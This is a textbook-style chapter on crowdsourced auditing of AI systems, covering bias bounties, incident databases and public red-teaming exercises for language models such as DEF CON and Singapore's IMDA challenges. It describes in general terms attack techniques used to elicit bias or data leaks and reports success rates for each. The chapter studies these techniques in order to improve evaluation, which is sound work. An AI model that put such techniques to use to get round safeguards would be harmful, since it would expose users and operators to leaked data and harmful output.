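*WeAudit* (2025), by Wesley Deng and colleagues, extended this work to generative AI. Their system lets users compare a model's outputs, see what others have found and write up a harm in a structured report. The team ran a three-week study with users, then asked people who build generative AI for a living whether they could act on the results. The structure helped users explain why an output was harmful, which is often unclear from a screenshot. But someone at the company still needs the time and authority to respond to the reports.

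### Checking a claim and protecting earlier fixes

Twitter's judges had to read every entry, and they rewarded entrants for finding problems, not for fixing them. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a bounty that a computer can judge. Each entrant submits a rule that defines a group and a new model that makes fewer errors on that group than the current model. Requiring a better model separates faults that someone can fix from cases that are hard for any model, such as recognizing a face behind a scarf.

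The organizer tests the submission on data that entrants haven't seen and calculates:

gain = group's share of all cases × reduction in the group's error rate

If the group makes up 10% of cases and its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or one percentage point. When this gain is large enough, the system uses the new model for members of the group and the old model for everyone else.

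A fix for one group could harm people who also belong to another. Suppose the organizer has already accepted a fix for women, and an entrant now submits a model for people over 60 that helps older men but makes more mistakes on older women. In this example, there are 500 women and 200 people over 60, with 100 people in both groups.

| | Errors before | With the new model for everyone over 60 | After women return to their earlier model |
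|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| People over 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The new model reduces errors among older people but partly undoes the fix for women. The system therefore checks every group from earlier accepted submissions. If a group's error rate has risen, the system switches that group back to the version that worked better for it. In the example, women keep the full fix and older men keep the improvement.

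The trade-offs of the COMPAS dispute don't arise here, because the aim is to reduce each group's errors rather than equalize error rates. The protection, which allows for small statistical errors, covers only groups that someone has already identified, so other groups could still end up worse off. Choosing a model by sex or race could also be illegal in some uses, such as hiring.

If the organizer pays in proportion to the gain, the total cost has a limit, because errors can't fall below zero. At $1,000 per percentage point, a model that starts with a 20% error rate can cost at most about $20,000. But fixing errors that affect small groups again earns little. Cutting the error rate for a 2% minority from 40% to 10% would earn $600, while cutting the rate for half the users from 10% to 8% would earn $1,000.

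Small gains are also harder to verify. An entrant who submits often enough may find a model that does well on the hidden data by luck. To guard against this, Globus-Harris and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires at least this many hidden cases:

n = 65 × ln(2U/δ) ÷ ε³

U is the number of submissions, δ is the accepted chance of a mistake, and ε is the smallest gain the test must detect. With 1,000 submissions, a 5% chance of a mistake and a gain of five percentage points, n is about 5.5 million cases. For the 2% minority, whose gain is 0.6 points, n exceeds three billion. Far fewer cases might be enough in practice, because the formula assumes the worst about how entrants behave. But it shows that an improvement is much easier to confirm for a large group than for a small one.

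The method also depends on having the right data. Such a bounty for the health algorithm that predicted patients' costs would have rewarded better cost predictions and left the main fault in place. Someone who knew that some sick patients were going without care might have noticed that fault.

### Harms that users cannot see

Twitter's users could investigate the cropper because anyone could compare the crop with the original picture and see who was missing. For many harms, users have no such comparison. In the earlier hiring example, a rejected woman saw only her own rejection, so even if she suspected bias, she could not tell whether she would have been hired as a man. Finding this kind of harm requires records from many people, so it still needs a planned audit or donated data.

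A comparison between two people can also mislead, because it cannot establish a pattern. In 2019 a technology entrepreneur reported that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Other customers shared similar stories. His complaint was a good reason to investigate, but New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women.

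Similar evidence of harm can receive very different amounts of public attention. Users complained about both racial and gender bias in Twitter's image cropper, and the people who began the complaints had similarly large followings, but only the complaint about race became a major public issue. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020, but consider the question open. Companies that fix whatever causes the most outrage will neglect groups with fewer members or less access to journalists.

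Users who report a harm publicly may also face harassment, and explaining the harm may mean revealing a private trait. Kucenko and colleagues summarize a workshop on bias bounties for queer people, where participants worried about being outed and about exposure to harmful material. Some wanted affected communities to run the bounties so that companies wouldn't control the rules.

Private reporting channels would protect people better, but they make it easier for a company to hide a problem. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, studied security bounties and found that the platforms running them typically let companies keep findings secret. It would be safer to keep the reporter's identity private and publish the flaw after a fixed time.

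### What incident databases add

Incident databases preserve reports that would otherwise disappear in old news stories and deleted posts. Anyone can submit a report to the best known, the AI Incident Database, where editors review submissions and group those that describe the same event. Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) described an archive of more than 1,000 reports. A developer planning a photo-labeling app can look up earlier failures, and an auditor can use them to decide what to test. A user with a new complaint may also find that others have reported similar problems.

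The number of entries in an incident database is a poor measure of how dangerous a product is. Suppose a database holds 40 incidents for a chatbot with 100 million users and 10 for a chatbot with 10 million. The second has fewer incidents but 2.5 times as many per user. This comparison still assumes that people report both products' failures equally often, but a famous company's mistakes attract more journalists. A rise in entries over time may mean that systems have become worse, that more people use them or that more people know where to report.

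These databases also share the blind spots of their contributors, because they record only events that somebody noticed, attributed to an algorithm and described in public. If a hiring program ranked a woman slightly too low, she would have nothing to submit, and neither would the thousands of other applicants who lost a chance in the same way.

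## Crowdsourced red-teaming of language models

An organization can recruit people to look for harms instead of waiting for users to notice them. In crowdsourced red-teaming, many testers follow common rules as they try to make a language model misbehave, and judges decide who succeeded. Since 2023, these exercises have produced thousands of examples of harmful answers but much less evidence of how often models fail, largely because most organizers kept better records of successes than of attempts.

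### The steps of an exercise

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran the 2024 Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge with Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit behind several bias bounties. The organizers documented nearly every step, and the account below comes from IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

1. Define the harm: experts from nine Asian countries ranked the stereotypes that worried them most. Indians put caste first, and South Koreans added physical appearance. The organizers settled on gender, geography, race and religion, and social class, plus a category for biases peculiar to one country.
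2. Recruit: 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore in November, and 308 people took part online in December.
3. Instruct: testers had to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking tricks. They didn't know which of four models they were talking to.
4. Reward: a success earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two and one point if it took three. Testers earned bonuses for covering several categories, for finding many cases in one category and for original approaches.
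5. Collect: a tester who thought an answer was biased flagged it and wrote down why.
6. Judge: trained annotators accepted or rejected each flagged answer. IMDA's side judged the English ones, and each country appointed an annotator for its own language.
7. Analyze: the organizers compared the accepted answers by language and type of bias.
8. Report: IMDA published the results in February 2025 and planned to build automated tests from the data. The models' developers had agreed to take part, so testers didn't need a safe harbor.

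In one of the accepted answers, a model wrote a scene about three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. There are six ways to match the three names with the three crimes, so a model that matched them at random would write this version one time in six. To find out whether the model favored it, an auditor would request the scene a hundred times and count how often this version appeared.

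### DEF CON 2023

The first large public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Participants tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organizers were Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and AI Village, the group that runs the conference's AI events.

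The slides *Generative Red Team Challenge* report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations in two and a half days. Judges accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 conversations that participants submitted as successes, which is 42% of submissions (the slides give 45%) and 15% of all conversations. The 15% is hard to interpret as a failure rate because a tester could make several attempts in one conversation or give up after one message.

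The 21 tasks included extracting a hidden credit card number, getting a wrong answer to a math problem and producing defamatory claims about a real person. The organizers linked each task to a principle in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so participants tested the models against a stated expectation.

Two of the tasks resembled paired tests. In one, participants had to show that a model answered similar questions differently for a majority group and a minority group. In the other, they had to get a model to do something harmful in another language that it would not do in English. Participants had 605 conversations on these two tasks combined, 3.5% of the total, and 2,350 on the credit card task alone. They were competing for graphics cards worth $4,500 each, and comparing a model's answers probably takes longer than tricking it.

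OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the main findings of the organizers' report. The most successful strategies, such as asking for a story or a role-play, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. A user who spoke with authority could get a model to agree with something false, so people might also do this by accident.

The data could not show which developer's model was safest, because the organizers didn't label the conversations by developer, and some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied products with extra filters. Some of the report's authors worked for Google and Cohere, whose models were in the test, and all the partners received the report before publication. The work was therefore not fully independent by the standards of an audit, though the authors disclosed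 this.

### Two American exercises in 2024

AI Village changed the format the following year, asking participants to test one openly available model, OLMo, and write reports about its flaws. Its *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explained that single examples can show developers where to look but aren't a proper evaluation. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the event less flashy and more procedural than its predecessor.

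*To Err is AI* (2024) describes how a panel from OLMo's own safety program judged reports about the model and paid cash bounties to people who showed that the public needed clearer information about its purpose, capabilities and hazards. Because a developer has a reason to reject reports about its own model, the organizers also arranged for independent experts to help settle disputes.

The other exercise was a national pilot that Humane Intelligence ran in September and October 2024 with Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). ARIA is a program of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also tested face recognition software. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025).

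Testers tried out three models in three scenarios. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. The harms varied greatly in seriousness, so a combined count of successes would mean little. The organizers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software at a security conference that October. Kennedy and colleagues describe the design of both events but give no success rates.

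### Why a share of successes is not a success rate

The in-person testers in Singapore flagged 2,209 answers, and the annotators accepted 1,335. Of the accepted answers, 69.4% were in regional languages rather than English. IMDA took this to indicate that the models' safeguards were weaker in those languages, but warned that the testers' language skills had influenced the result.

The 69.4% is very weak evidence about safeguards, because it depends on how much testing people did in each language. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts in English, of which 100 succeed, and 3,000 attempts in regional languages, of which 225 succeed. Regional languages then account for 69% of the successes, although the success rate is 10% in English and 7.5% in regional languages. Nobody published the number of attempts in Singapore, but 62.5% of the flagged answers were in regional languages, which accounts for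 much of the 69.4%.

The ranking of biases has the same problem. Gender bias accounted for 26.1% of successes, more than any other category, and IMDA suggested that developers could use the breakdown to decide where to strengthen safeguards. But gender also accounted for 25.8% of the flagged answers, so it ranked first mainly because testers submitted more answers in that category.

IMDA also published what it called success rates of 49.2% in English and 67.2% in regional languages. At one point its report describes such a figure as a share of "all prompts", but the calculation includes only answers that testers had flagged. If a tester tries 50 prompts, flags two answers and has both accepted, this method gives a success rate of 100%, even though only 4% of the prompts succeeded.

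These figures measure how often an annotator agreed with a tester. Different people judged English and the regional languages, so stricter judges in English could explain some or all of the gap. IMDA said that testers and annotators had their own ideas of what counted as bias.

Testers needed only one prompt for 86.1% of the successes, so people can elicit bias without a long conversation. But the scoring gave testers three times as many points for a success with one prompt as for a success with three, so this figure doesn't show that single prompts work better than longer exchanges.

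### Counting attempts in 2026

IMDA ran another exercise in January 2026 and this time counted attempts. Its *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make simulated AI applications leak confidential data. Each tester had three hours to attempt seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language.

Testers usually had to prove a leak by retrieving a flag, a hidden string of text unique to each tester. A program can check a flag, so no annotator had to decide whether an answer was harmful. IMDA then divided the successes by all attempts, which gives a true attack success rate.

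| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an application's failure to recognize the same intent in different languages | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Using spellings or encodings that filters do not recognize | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using politeness, authority or local customs | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Disguising the request as a legitimate task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

Regional languages had higher rates for three of the four types, though the difference for disguised tasks was only one percentage point. Attacks that relied on politeness, authority or local customs worked better in English. A count of successes alone would not have shown these differences.

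Counting attempts also helps with individual cases. One tester's prompt worked on the first attempt in Khmer, but the same prompt took 58 attempts in English. A tally of successes alone would have recorded one for each language.

The report omits the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. With 100 attempts per figure, the 11-point gap in the first row could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points. With 1,000 attempts per figure, the margin would be about four points and the gap would be convincing. The 31-point gap in the second row would be significant in either case.

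The regional figures are also averages of country rates, which can differ greatly from the success rate across all attempts. Suppose testers in one country succeed in 8 of 10 attempts and testers in another succeed in 38 of 190. The two countries' rates average 50%, but only 23% of all attempts succeed. Publishing the number of successes and attempts for each country would solve both problems.

### What still biases a success rate

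Counting attempts doesn't correct for differences in the testers' skill. The top three scorers at DEF CON in 2023 had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%, about twice the overall share. This comparison exaggerates the effect of skill because it singles out the winners, but some testers are clearly better than others. In Singapore in 2026, everyone solved at least one task in each language, but only six people solved them all. If one country sends security specialists and another sends linguists, we can't use their success rates to judge in which language a model is safer.

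Points influence what people try, as they did in Twitter's bias bounty. In 2026, the first person to solve a task earned the most points, and the task lost value with each further solution, which rewarded speed. The rules also banned brute force, which a criminal could use.

The organizers' choice of systems can matter even more. The applications in 2026 ran on two openly available models, SEA-LION and Google's Gemma, and this version of SEA-LION was built on Gemma. One application had no meaningful safeguards, because the organizers wanted an easy task. Replacing it with a hard task would have lowered the success rates without making any AI product safer. The four rates for each language are also hard to compare with one another, because testers used different attacks on different tasks.

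Testers' decisions about when to stop are a less obvious source of bias. A tester gains nothing by retrieving the same flag twice, so the best testers move on after a few attempts while the others keep adding failures. Suppose a skilled tester succeeds in 50% of attempts and a novice in 5%. If both make 100 attempts, the combined rate is 27.5%. If both stop at their first success, the skilled tester needs two attempts on average and the novice needs 20. With the same testers and the same model, the combined rate is then two successes in 22 attempts, or 9%.

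Organizers could reduce this bias by giving everyone a fixed number of attempts on each task, or by reporting how many testers had succeeded after one attempt, five attempts and so on. They could also rerun each of the testers' attacks many times. IMDA found that the same prompt could cause a data leak on one run but not on another, so it advises developers not to rely on a single refusal. By the rule of three, even a long run of refusals doesn't rule out occasional leaks.

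*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that these problems affect the whole field. It says people often use attack success rates to call one model safer, or one attack stronger, than another when the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024) likewise warns that red-teaming is not the same as safety benchmarking.

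### How instructions change the result

The wording of the instructions can also change the success rate. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. The instructions ranged from one line to more than 500 words. Some listed categories of harm with criteria for each, while others never explained what counted as harmful.

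The team then ran a simulation with AI agents as the attackers. They took the instructions given to human testers in five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the category, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed named a particular poison.

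This produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five models, for a total of 22,500. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
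| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |

Only the first row comes from a true experiment, because the team deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail in the instructions. The averages in that row hide a difference between harms. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, but the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate for psychological harm, 22.7%.

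The other rows are weaker evidence. Whether a set of instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, so something else about those originals may explain the differences. The team adjusted for this statistically, but five originals are too few to rule out that explanation.

The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. The team estimated that a typical change of harm would raise a 17% success rate to about 20%, and a typical change of model to about 21%. An exercise that finds few problems may therefore have given its testers unhelpful instructions. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them when the full text could help criminals.

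Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may lower an AI tester's success rate by triggering the model's refusals, which would not stop a human tester from trying. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with people. Even if definitions did lower the success rate for human testers, auditors need a clear expectation to test against, and an exercise with a clear definition would give a developer a better idea of what to fix.

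### Who attacks, who judges and what it costs them

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried a more controlled form of human red-teaming. They collected 8,360 conversations between 225 testers and one of the company's models. A program wrote each tester's instructions by combining randomly chosen elements, such as the safety rule to break and how aggressively to try. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also assigned a group to target, such as Hispanic men. Judges then rated every conversation, including those in which the tester had failed.

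Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks. The team had expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group better, but found no significant difference in success between members and other attackers. The judges' identity mattered more. Judges from the targeted group thought the model had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other judges. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

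The choice of judges could therefore change a reported rate of hate speech by nine points. Averaging the judges' scores would hide this disagreement, so STAR had two judges rate each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third judge read both explanations and gave another rating, and the team kept all three.

Agreement was still only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges disagreed about whether to excuse harmful stereotypes in fiction and whether to blame the model when a tester had tricked it. Better instructions could have settled some of these cases in advance. In Singapore in 2024, annotators had to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some would have preferred a sliding scale.

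Weidinger and colleagues also compared red-teaming conversations with real ones that users had flagged as undesirable. They sorted samples of each into 20 groups of similar text. About 30% of the user-flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, but only 1.3% of STAR's and 0.4% of DEF CON's did. Differences in writing style may explain some of this gap, but it is still a good reason not to treat a red-teaming success rate as the failure rate that ordinary users face.

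Testers also have to read the harmful output they elicit. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that repeated exposure to such material has psychologically harmed content moderators. It proposes studying whether the same happens to red-teamers but reports no measurements, and non-disclosure agreements make the work hard to study. The risk probably differs between a volunteer who red-teams for an hour at a conference and a contractor who does it every day.

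STAR paid its testers and judges for their time, so they had no reason to rush, and based the rates on the local living wage. It also built in rest breaks and let people opt out. But it matched judges to the targeted group, so they read hatred aimed at their own group. This matching made the judgments more sensitive and probably made the work harder.

Automated red-teaming still exposes people to disturbing content, because somebody has to check the results. When Feffer and colleagues reviewed the output of their AI attackers, they had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

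### Whether public exercises are worth running

In 2023 an American executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times, without making clear who should do it or what should happen afterward. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, including one at DEF CON 2023, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to publish. Crowds worked under tight time limits and concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, which left harder ones untested.

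None of the six exercises led a company to withhold a model. The companies proposed or made fixes, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether these had worked. Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red-teaming as the answer to every risk would "verge on security theater". They listed questions for organizers, such as which version they are testing, how much risk is acceptable, who must fix the problems and how anyone will check the fix.

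Kennedy and colleagues accept that red-teaming won't solve every problem but argue for opening it to the public. A company's own team may be too uniform, may know too much about the product and may look only for harms the company has already defined. A public exercise brings in people who know how others will use a model in a particular place. It also helps small companies that can't afford a red team.

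The 2024 Singapore exercise supports part of this argument. A team in California might not have thought to test for caste bias, or noticed that a model had accepted an insulting explanation of a Thai idiom. But showing that the public finds more than insiders would require giving both groups the same model and the same amount of time. Kennedy and colleagues report no such comparison, and several of them worked for the organizations that ran the exercises.

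The two papers conflict less than their tones suggest. Feffer and colleagues also found that, in all six cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. That is a good reason to run public exercises to search for unknown problems, but it doesn't justify accepting one as proof that a model is safe, as a company or regulator might be tempted to do.

More structure could have drawbacks. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people may share less about weaknesses if they think it is one. Detailed instructions can also steer testers away from unexpected problems. STAR offers some evidence that this can be avoided, because its conversations were no more clustered than those from exercises with looser instructions.

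Organizers could combine the two methods by letting people search freely and then separately measuring what those people find, much as the AdFisher team did. If a tester reports that a model associates one region with crime, the organizers could write matched questions about several regions, change the order of the names and run every version many times. Several exercises have already used parts of this approach.

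| Audit practice | Use in red-teaming | Exercises that did it |
|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | Make the same request about two groups or in two languages | DEF CON 2023, in two of 21 tasks; Singapore 2026, in part (same tasks in both languages, but testers wrote their own prompts) |
| Counted attempts | Record failures as well as successes | STAR; Singapore 2026, without publishing the totals; DEF CON 2023, in part (it counted conversations) |
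| A stated expectation | Define before the test what the model should not do | All of them, though neither Singapore exercise set an acceptable failure rate |
| Planned disclosure | Agree who receives the findings, who settles disputes and when the data become public | DEF CON 2024; DEF CON 2023, in part (partners saw the report before publication) |
| Re-test after the fix | Repeat the attacks on the repaired model, as researchers did after *Gender Shades* | None reported one; IMDA recommended it to developers in 2026 |
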